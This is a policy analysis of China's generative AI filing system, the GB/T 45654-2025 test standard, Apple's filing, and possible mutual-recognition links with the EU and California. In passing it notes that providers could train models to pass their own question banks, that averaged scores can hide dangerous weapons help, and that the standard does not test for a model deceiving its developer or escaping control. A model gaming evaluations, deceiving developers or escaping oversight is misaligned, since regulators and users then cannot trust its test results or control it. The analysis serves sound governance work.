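The oldest type of filing is algorithm filing. Rules from March 2022 cover algorithms that recommend or rank content, for example in news feeds, short-video apps and online shops. If such a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun. Rules on "deep synthesis" from January 2023 extended algorithm filing to services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them. A provider files online within ten working days of starting the service, describing the algorithm's type and use and attaching a self-assessment.

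The second procedure, the filing of generative AI services, is much more demanding. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China built a separate review for generative AI, with its own application, tests and public list. A company with a new chatbot may have to go through both procedures.

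Registration is for applications that directly call a model someone else has already filed. A local cyberspace office handles it, and the application's provider does not have to put the model through national review again.

| Procedure | Who uses it | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation and deep synthesis services that can shape opinion, and suppliers of deep synthesis technology | Cyberspace Administration | Within ten working days of starting the service |
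| Generative AI filing | Providers of public generative AI services that can shape opinion | Provincial office, then the national regulator | Before launch |
| Registration | Providers of applications that directly call a filed model | Local cyberspace office | Before launch |

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed filing and 435 applications had completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more filings and 46 more registrations in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 filings and 49 registrations in March and April. That brings the total to 868 filings and 530 registrations in just over two years.

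### One chatbot from application to public listing

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot. It applies to the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration. Its main document is a safety assessment, which it can carry out itself or commission from an outside firm. It also sends:

- an application form describing the model, its training data and the planned service
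- the user agreement
- the rules it gives to people who label training data
- its list of blocked keywords
- its bank of test questions

The Interim Measures do not list these documents. Provincial offices ask for them in their own guidance, so the details can vary.

The Shanghai office checks the documents and tries out the chatbot through test accounts. If it finds problems, the company has to fix them and resubmit. Otherwise the office passes the application to the national regulator, which consults other departments and can run more tests. The official tests matter because the company writes its own question bank and could train the model to do well on it.

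If the national regulator is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and names it in a public notice. The company must then show users the model's name and number. For a company that cannot launch without a number, filing differs little from getting a licence, although in Chinese administrative law it is supposed to be closer to notifying an authority. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes the regulator as granting approval.

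How long filing takes depends partly on where a company applies. Beijing's authorities offer applicants individual guidance and say they have cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city also has the most experience with filing, accounting for 30 percent of all filed models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

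The rules are less clear about what a company must do after changing its model. Under the 2022 rules, a provider has ten working days to update an algorithm filing after a change. The Interim Measures set no threshold for how large a change to a generative model requires a new filing. Under the national standard, providers should repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update, but the standard does not define "important". A company that improves its model every few weeks has to decide for itself whether each update qualifies, or ask the provincial office.

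### The tests in GB/T 45654-2025

The standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies by itself. But *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) states that the standard supports filing, registration and testing, and a provider that ignored it would struggle to show that its service was safe enough. Chinese agencies, universities and companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, drafted the standard.

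The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk and every language the service supports, and must update it at least once a month.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
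| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. In a bank of 2,000, the provider can choose which of the risks the other 870 cover.

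At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The drafters based the standard on a February 2024 document, published in English by AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That document required a sample of at least 1,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass.

The provider also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. According to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions, testers take 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

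| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 in the 2024 document | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

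A provider must sample each source before collecting training data from it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample again after collection, filter everything it keeps, and record where the data came from. It also needs a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly, to catch forbidden content.

It is uncertain how strictly the regulator applies these provisions, such as the one in the standard asking companies to get people's consent before training on their personal information. In a note to its English translation of the standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

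### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though some overlap with these dangers. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, could endanger health or national security, and a question asking for them would belong in the bank of questions to refuse. But the standard does not require a provider to find out whether its model could give an expert useful help with a biological weapon.

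An average pass rate could also hide such an ability. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled questions ask for help with weapons, and the model gives dangerous help every time but answers the other 980 harmlessly. It would score 98 percent, well above the pass mark. The refusal test might catch the problem, but it allows up to 15 wrong answers in 300. Regulators in California and the EU would care much more about the 20 dangerous answers than about the average.

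The standard's cybersecurity rules mostly protect the provider's own system. A provider must look for weaknesses in its code and hidden backdoors in its model, watch for malicious inputs, and keep the system used for training separate from the one that serves users. These measures could help prevent the theft of model weights, a risk the American and European laws also address. But the measures do not test whether the model itself could break into someone else's network.

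The standard also does not require testing whether a model would deceive its developer or escape the developer's control. This reflects the filing system's purpose of controlling services that can influence the Chinese public. A small chatbot with many users can need a filing even though a far more powerful model that a company uses only internally does not.

### Incident reports within hours

China's shortest reporting deadlines come from its general cybersecurity rules. National measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 1, 2025, require most companies that run an online service in mainland China to report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A full report is due within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

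An incident is serious enough if, among other things, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The measures set no separate test for AI.

Suppose a company with a chatbot filed in China discovers at noon on March 1 that someone has copied its model's weights, and nobody has been hurt. If the theft counts as a direct loss above the limit, the company must report it to Chinese authorities by 4 p.m. The company could argue that it has lost nothing directly because it still has the original weights, but it would have to decide by then whether to report. The EU would give it until March 6, and California and New York would not require a report.

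California and New York can treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident. The Chinese measures, however, cover harm to networks, data and online services, so deception that caused no such harm would probably fall outside them.

The Interim Measures also require a provider that finds its service generating illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They set no deadline in hours.

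### What changed in 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, and contains the first provision on AI in a Chinese law of that rank. The provision promises support for research and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not change the filing procedure.

New measures on human-like AI followed later in the year. The Cyberspace Administration had published a draft in December (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. The measures extend Chinese AI regulation further into how services affect their users, but bring it no closer to the American idea of catastrophic risk.

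In July, the regulator published its first list of generative AI services that run on phones. The national standard already required these phones to check generated content with tools such as keyword libraries, keep safety logs, and receive updates when online. The list showed that foreign phone makers could also complete the filing process.

### Registration is recognition inside China

The lighter registration procedure works much like the recognition arrangements in finance and product safety. If a travel company builds an assistant on Alibaba's Qwen model, which has been on the filing list since 2023, the company registers the assistant with its local cyberspace office and identifies the model. It doesn't have to assess Qwen's training data again, because Alibaba has already done so and the local office accepts Alibaba's filing.

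The travel company remains responsible for its own service, including handling complaints and stopping illegal content. It also normally has to use the model unmodified. If the company trained Qwen further on its own data, the filed assessment would no longer describe the model in use, and the company would generally need its own filing.

This recognition is easy to arrange because the same regulator oversees both procedures. It knows which tests Alibaba had to pass, can inspect the documents, and can act against either company. It doesn't have to compare two countries' laws or rely on a foreign regulator.

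The arrangement also gives companies a strong reason to choose a Chinese model. If the travel company replaced Qwen with an unfiled American model, it would have no filing to rely on when it registered. The 2024 document included an explicit instruction that providers building on another company's model use a filed one. The new standard's requirements for models do not appear to repeat that instruction, but registration still depends on a filed model.

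### How Apple reached the filing list

In the United States, Apple pairs its own AI features with OpenAI's ChatGPT, but it cannot do so in China, where ChatGPT is not available. Chinese law does not explicitly require foreign phone makers to find a domestic partner, but industry experts quoted in *Apple, Samsung turn to Chinese AI rivals to stay competitive* (Jie, 2026) described working with one as the practical way to meet the rules. Samsung chose Baidu as its partner in 2024.

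Alibaba confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use its AI in China. Apple Intelligence completed its filing on July 8, 2026, according to the news site 凤凰网's *国行iPhone 15 Pro及以上机型新增Apple智能和通义千问备案，支持机型与Apple智能吻合* (2026). A week later the regulator published a notice listing seven phone services, including Apple's and Samsung's. 李 (2026) reported in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* that the notice cited the Interim Measures and named a Shanghai subsidiary as Apple's filing company. Apple's was the full filing, although MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) uses the word "registered".

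The process was probably slow. Apple's filing number appears to contain a date, June 16, 2025. If Apple applied then, it waited almost 13 months, compared with the two-month average that Beijing reports.

Three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, rather than simply putting its name on Alibaba's model (AsiaOne, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, 2026). According to Jie, Apple's models will handle features such as live translation and photo editing, while Qwen will support Siri, writing tools and questions about images. Industry sources also said that Alibaba had built a filter to make Apple's output meet Chinese content rules. Neither company has explained how the filter works, but the standard's rules for phones would require something like it.

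Apple also benefited from filings that Alibaba already held. In September, the industry ministry renewed the licences that let recent iPhones connect to Chinese networks, and the new records include three AI filing numbers. One is Apple's, and the other two are for Qwen and another Alibaba model. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) describes all three as newly filed, but Alibaba's numbers contain dates from 2023 and 2024, so the ministry seems to have added Alibaba's existing filings to the phones' records.

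By early December 2026, Apple was close to publicly launching Apple Intelligence in China. Developers in mainland China began testing the features on November 4, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). Apple has confirmed a December release as part of iOS 27.3, but without its newest version of Siri (Constantin, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, 2026).

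### Whether a foreign model or assessment has ever counted

A foreign company can therefore complete a Chinese filing, and Apple has probably done so with a model it trained itself. Reuters described Apple as the first foreign company with approval to offer its own model in China. But Apple reportedly made this model for China, with a Chinese partner's help, and filed it through a Chinese subsidiary. There is no public evidence that a developer has filed the ordinary international version of a model such as Claude or ChatGPT.

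The filing lists cannot fully settle the question because they name a service and the company that filed it, but not necessarily who trained the underlying model. A Chinese company could have built a filed service on a foreign model with downloadable weights, and the list might not show it.

The Interim Measures encourage international cooperation on AI, but neither they nor the requirements of GB/T 45654 include a procedure for accepting another country's approval, audit or certificate. The only document GB/T 45654 incorporates into its rules is a Chinese standard on terminology. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a Californian transparency report or a signature on the EU Code of Practice would not replace the question bank, the data checks or the regulator's own review.

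No foreign assessment appears to have replaced a step in the filing process in practice either. The evidence for this is weaker, because the regulator does not publish applications or explain its decisions. Apple or Samsung could have attached foreign test results, and officials could have read them. That would be evidence reuse, and both companies would still have had to file.

Foreign test results would often be of little use anyway, because the standard calls for tests in every language a service supports, on risks defined by Chinese law. A thorough American test for biological weapons risk might reassure a Chinese official, but it would not cover separatism or defamation, or show whether the model refused too many questions about Chinese history.

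### What a Chinese filing is worth abroad

No EU or American authority appears to give formal weight to a Chinese filing. The state clauses accept only federal documents, and the AI Act has no equivalence procedure for frontier models.

The documents prepared for a Chinese filing could still serve as evidence in the EU. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have not signed the Code, could send the AI Office their Chinese safety assessments as part of their alternative means of compliance. The tests for discrimination and privacy might even help as evidence on risks to fundamental rights.

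But the AI Office would have to look at individual questions and answers before relying on a score. In the Chinese tests, criticizing the government can count as a failure and refusing to discuss it as a success. A European regulator concerned with freedom of expression might judge both answers the opposite way. The filing number alone would show that the service had satisfied the Chinese regulator, but almost nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

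## Whether a bridge to Chinese filing could be built

A foreign regulator learns very little from a Chinese filing number, but a company has to prepare a lot of evidence to get one, and some of it could be useful abroad. Suppose the Shanghai company in the earlier example has completed its filing and now wants to sell access to its newest model in California and the EU. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns more than $500 million a year. California would treat the company as a large frontier developer, and the model would fall in the EU's top tier.

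### What the company could reuse

| Filing document | Possible use abroad | What it lacks | Difficulty in handing it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | Basic facts about the model | Any assessment of catastrophic risk | Technical details may need export clearance |
| User agreement | Restrictions on use | Terms that suit foreign law | Little, since users already see it |
| Records of training data | The EU's public summary of training content | Whether copyright holders objected | May contain personal or sensitive data |
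| Safety assessment | Evidence on system security, discrimination and privacy | Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Chinese authorities may have to approve |
| Question bank and answers | Some evidence on fundamental rights | The same tests | Politically sensitive, and publishing it would spoil the tests |
| Rules for data labellers | How staff taught the model to refuse | Results | May reveal political instructions |
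| Keyword library | Almost none | Any measure of what the model can do | Politically sensitive |

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* lists seven basic items that California's transparency report must contain. The company could take most of them from the application form and user agreement in its Chinese filing. The filing would provide almost nothing for the report's four items on catastrophic risk and outside evaluation, and the company would have to write its Californian framework from scratch.

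The filing would help more in the EU. At least 450 of the 2,000 test questions must concern discrimination, which bears on fundamental rights. The company's records of its data sources would also help it write the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires. But the Act also requires a copyright policy, and a list of sources does not show whether the copyright holders had opted out of AI training.

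Even the relevant results may not apply to the version sold abroad, because the company tested its chatbot with Chinese keyword filters in place and after training it to refuse certain political questions. If it removes the filters for foreign customers, or retrains the model to answer more freely, it will have to repeat the tests on that version.

### What it may be unable to hand over

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement can also cover administrative regulators, so the article may apply to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate companies and propose fines. A company would risk breaking the law by sending test logs from Shanghai to Brussels without approval.

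California's rules look easier to reconcile with Article 36, because companies publish most SB 53 documents on their own websites. A Chinese official might still object to what a company published, and SB 53 does not list a conflict with Chinese law as a ground for redaction.

A Chinese company may also need permission to send its model abroad. 张颖 (2026) argues in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, that running a Chinese model on European servers could count as both a technology export and a data transfer. The company would have to check whether it needed an export licence and a security assessment of the data.

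The company could avoid some of these problems by having a subsidiary in Singapore or Europe run the missing tests and keep the results there. Article 36 would then be less of an obstacle, because it covers data stored in China. The company would still need to get the model to the subsidiary.

### No well-known Chinese developer has signed the EU Code

The well-known Chinese developers are still missing from the European Commission's list of signatories, and TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the first version of the list. Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign, whatever its nationality.

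Chinese model developers have also stayed out of a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, and 张颖 names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese one. 张颖 suggests that signing and expanding in Europe could prompt Beijing to restrict exports of frontier model weights, while staying out means closer scrutiny from European regulators. This is a plausible explanation for the developers' decision not to sign, but they have not confirmed it.

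No Chinese developer appears to have published a framework or transparency report for SB 53, perhaps because none has had to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's computing threshold in October 2025. A Chinese developer could have crossed it since then, but to confirm that, California would need to know how much computing the company had used.

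By early 2025, 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of voluntary domestic AI safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

### What Chinese officials have proposed

Chinese officials support common standards and some kind of mutual recognition, but have not explained how either would apply to filing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". It does not say who would run these platforms or which assessments they would accept. The phrase appears in a passage about helping developing countries build expertise, so it may be meant for those countries more than for California or the EU.

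The same plan supports the work of ISO and other international standards bodies, and calls for more compatible standards and for countries to share information about AI safety risks. But its principles include respect for national sovereignty, which China could cite to keep its own review of every public chatbot.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, followed in September 2025. Companies have no legal duty to comply with it, but it is much closer to American and European concerns than the filing standard is. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the framework covers risks such as the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and suggests measures such as kill switches and evaluation systems. The framework also calls for cooperation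 on AI rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS.

The Framework could eventually influence what companies have to test. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, and predicts that new national standards will build on them. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the Framework may guide future policy because it involved leading government-linked technical bodies as well as companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. A Chinese professor quoted by China Daily (2025) said it matches international practice, but his example was the labelling of AI-generated content, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

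Evidence from 2026 on whether such a bridge could be built is mixed. In July, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported an agreement on a new international body. Geopolitechs had expected China to use such a body to represent it abroad while the Cyberspace Administration kept its domestic rules, which would leave filing unchanged. In October, however, the Chinese commerce ministry said it had repeatedly proposed talks with the United States on mutual recognition for laboratories that test electronics, and that Washington had responded negatively.

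### Five possible links

| Link | What it would show | Who must agree | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident-report format | The same basic facts in each country | Each regulator separately | Different definitions and deadlines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from China | That a company has a working management system | Accreditation bodies and the regulator receiving it | Weak evidence about models; distrust of Chinese assessors |
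| Joint tests in a third country | How one version of a model performed | Developer, host and testers; China if it controls the export | Secret tests and later updates |
| Supervised access to records | That the evidence behind a report exists | Chinese authorities and the foreign regulator | Too little pressure on China to agree |
| Certification of whole countries | That national rules and enforcement meet a minimum | The main AI powers | Rival interests and fear of spying |

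#### A shared form for incident reports

Regulators could agree on a common form for companies to report when an incident happened, which model it involved, what harm it caused and what they have done about it. Officials could then compare reports from different countries, and companies would not have to reorganise the same facts during an emergency, though the form would not prove that the answers were true.

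This link needs no treaty, because each regulator could adopt the form on its own and add the questions its law requires. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that standards involving both the United States and China are best suited to building trust and setting a basic level of safety, and gives incident response plans as an example. At a United Nations discussion in 2026, one co-chair called for incident reports that work across countries.

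A common form would not create a common duty to report, and the deadlines would still differ. If China's four-hour deadline applied to a theft of the Shanghai company's model weights, the company might know only that someone had copied them when the report was due, and would have to fill in much of the form later.

It might also have to leave out the most useful part, the incident's root cause. The EU asks for this, but the cause could be a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities restrict giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. If the form had a separate technical annex, the company could send the rest on time.

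#### Certificates from China

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show the AI Office that the Shanghai company had assigned responsibility for AI risks and kept records of its decisions. China's national accreditation body would need to accredit the certifier for that standard, and foreign accreditation bodies would need to accept that accreditation. The AI Office or California could then decide how much weight to give the certificate.

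The certificate would be weak evidence even if everyone trusted it, because it does not describe what a model can do. Trust is also low. On October 29, 2026, the FCC, the US communications regulator, voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies in China that test electronics for the American market. The ban takes effect on December 1, 2028, and also covers the bodies that accredit laboratories, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026).

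The FCC gave two reasons, security and reciprocity. Until 2015, it accepted foreign tests only from countries that had a mutual recognition agreement with the United States (FCC, 2026). China has no such agreement, but the FCC then dropped the condition, and by 2025 laboratories in China were testing 82 percent of electronics, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, also warned that the laboratories see confidential product information months before release and could use it to steal intellectual property.

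An agreement between the United States and China could remove the complaint about reciprocity. It might not help laboratories that the Chinese government owns or controls, because the FCC barred those in 2025. By April 2026, the FCC had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories.

None of this legally prevents California or the EU from reading an AI certificate issued in China. But American officials who worry about a laboratory seeing a new phone early would probably worry more about a Chinese assessor with access to an unreleased American model. A reciprocal arrangement would have to let Chinese assessors into American companies too. Certificates for Chinese companies alone would be easier to accept, though China would have less reason to offer them.

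#### Tests in Singapore

Singapore has led joint tests with Western governments and has contacts with Chinese researchers. In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working on AI safety, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a workshop on shared approaches to safety testing. More than 20 people from over six countries attended. They did not test a model together, so the workshop is evidence of little more than interest.

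A laboratory in Singapore could test whether the Shanghai company's model would help with weapons or cyberattacks, or try to escape human control. Chinese and European experts would agree on the questions and watch the tests, and each regulator would get the model's answers as well as its score. Leaving out political content would avoid an argument about what counts as a good answer. The company would have to consent, and China could block the test if sending the model abroad required an export licence.

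The results would describe one version of the model under one set of tests. If the laboratory asked 300 independent questions about biological weapons, a model that gives dangerous help 1 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of giving no dangerous answers. If the company updated the model a week later, the results might no longer apply.

Secrecy would limit the tests too. Other governments are unlikely to show Chinese experts their best questions about weapons, and Chinese officials may not want foreigners to see how Chinese models fail. The laboratory might have to use less sensitive questions, which would miss some dangers. Independent evaluators might find it easier to work together than government institutes would. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants in 2026 broadly agreed on the need for more evaluators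 outside those institutes.

Foreign testers can evaluate models with downloadable weights without China's help. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested DeepSeek's models and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Joint tests would be most useful for models that Chinese companies keep private. They could also show whether the two sides disagree about the facts or only about how much risk to accept.

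#### Inspectors in Hong Kong

The United States and China have already settled one dispute about access to sensitive company records. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of audit firms, to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Chinese authorities had long refused to allow full inspections in China. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in a company's shares if the regulator could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

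On August 26, 2022, the two sides signed an agreement that let the American regulator choose which firms and audits to examine, see the complete files and interview staff. The regulator could restrict some sensitive details, such as personal information, to viewing only. Its inspectors then spent about two months in Hong Kong reviewing eight audits by two firms, and in December the regulator announced that it had obtained full access. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

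This is encouraging because China let the inspectors in and they were still able to find fault with the work. The AI Office could use a similar arrangement to choose some of the Shanghai company's tests, read the original logs in Hong Kong and question the staff who ran them. That would show whether the company had run the tests and described them honestly. The AI Office would still need access to the model to find out whether the tests were good enough.

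The Cyberspace Administration and any other Chinese authority that controls the data or the technology would have to agree. No US federal office currently supervises frontier developers in this way, although the FRONTIER Act would create one. A US state could ask a company to arrange a visit but would struggle to negotiate the terms with Beijing.

A foreign regulator would also have less leverage than the United States had in 2022. A trading ban would have cut many large Chinese companies off from American investors. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but if the weights are public, European customers could keep using the copies they had downloaded. China may also regard records about a frontier model as much more sensitive than a company's accounts.

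Access to audit files might not be enough for American politicians. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Trusted Foreign Auditing Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced three years after the agreement, would ban trading in some companies if they used a "compromised" auditor. An auditor could count as compromised just because it was subject to Chinese law, even if American inspectors could read every file.

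#### Certifying whole countries

The most ambitious link would certify countries instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that had adopted them and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

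Under one version of the proposal, a certified country would license the development and release of models above 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. None of the regimes compared here would qualify today. Chinese filing resembles a licence to launch a service, but a company can train a model without filing. The American states and the EU do not require a licence for training or launch.

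Civil aviation is the best precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national safety systems, and American regulators can bar a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short. China also takes part, and its aviation law accepts foreign certificates for aircraft and crew if the rules behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. China has therefore been willing to recognise foreign approvals in a field where safety matters and a common standard exists.

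AI lacks such a standard, and the leading countries have less in common. Trager and colleagues accept that some governments might use inspections to learn about rival companies. To reduce this risk, they would have national regulators deal with local companies while the international body examined the regulators. That would protect secrets, but it would mean trusting the Cyberspace Administration to report honestly on Chinese developers. The ban on imports could also be hard to enforce, because people can copy model weights across a border in minutes.

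Certification would not exempt the Shanghai company from European law either. Countries often treat the international aviation rules as a minimum and add their own, and they could do the same with AI. A certificate might help the company enter the EU market, but the company would still have to send the AI Office a model report unless the EU changed its law.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries if a global agreement proves too difficult, but that could now lead to rival groups. Brookings describes China as wanting to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance. If the United States and China each led a group with its own certificate, a developer might need both, and neither group would have to accept the other's evidence.

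### Whether limited links would do more good than harm

European companies already use Chinese models, and refusing to work with Chinese regulators will not change that. 张颖 points to the engineering company Siemens, which has built Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. An early warning about a stolen model, or a test showing that a Chinese model can help make a weapon, would be useful to the AI Office even if it distrusted the sender. Officials could check the warning or repeat the test without exempting the company from any rule.

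A link could make a company's claims look better checked than they are. If the Shanghai company passed a short test in Singapore, its salespeople could advertise a model "tested under an international programme" without mentioning that the model had changed since. A customer might then skip its own tests. Understaffed officials could make the same mistake if they saw a certificate from a body they assumed someone else had checked.

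American accusations about how Chinese companies build their models strengthen this objection. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

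The dispute matters for the Shanghai company's paperwork because the EU's template for summarising training data includes a question about data generated by other AI models. If the company had used an American model's outputs, an honest answer could support a claim against it in the United States. The AI Office might not be able to tell from the filing records whether the company had left something out.

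Open-weight models have become a separate political problem. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees wanted to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A federal agency would find it hard to recognise Chinese safety assessments, even just to compare test results, while Congress was considering such a ban.

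American companies' safety claims also need checking, and much of what they tell California is their own account of tests they ran. But the AI Office can question these companies without first asking whether a provision like Article 36 forbids them to answer. The case against accepting Chinese certificates is therefore stronger than the case against shared tests. The AI Office would have to trust a certificate's assessor, whom it could not easily supervise, but it could check a shared test by asking for the model and the answers and repeating the parts that mattered.

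China could make all of this easier without an agreement by adding tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control to its filing standard, since its Framework 2.0 already names some of these dangers. The Shanghai company would then have relevant results before it approached a foreign regulator, and both sides could begin by comparing how they tested the same risk. The company would still need permission from Chinese officials to send the results abroad.
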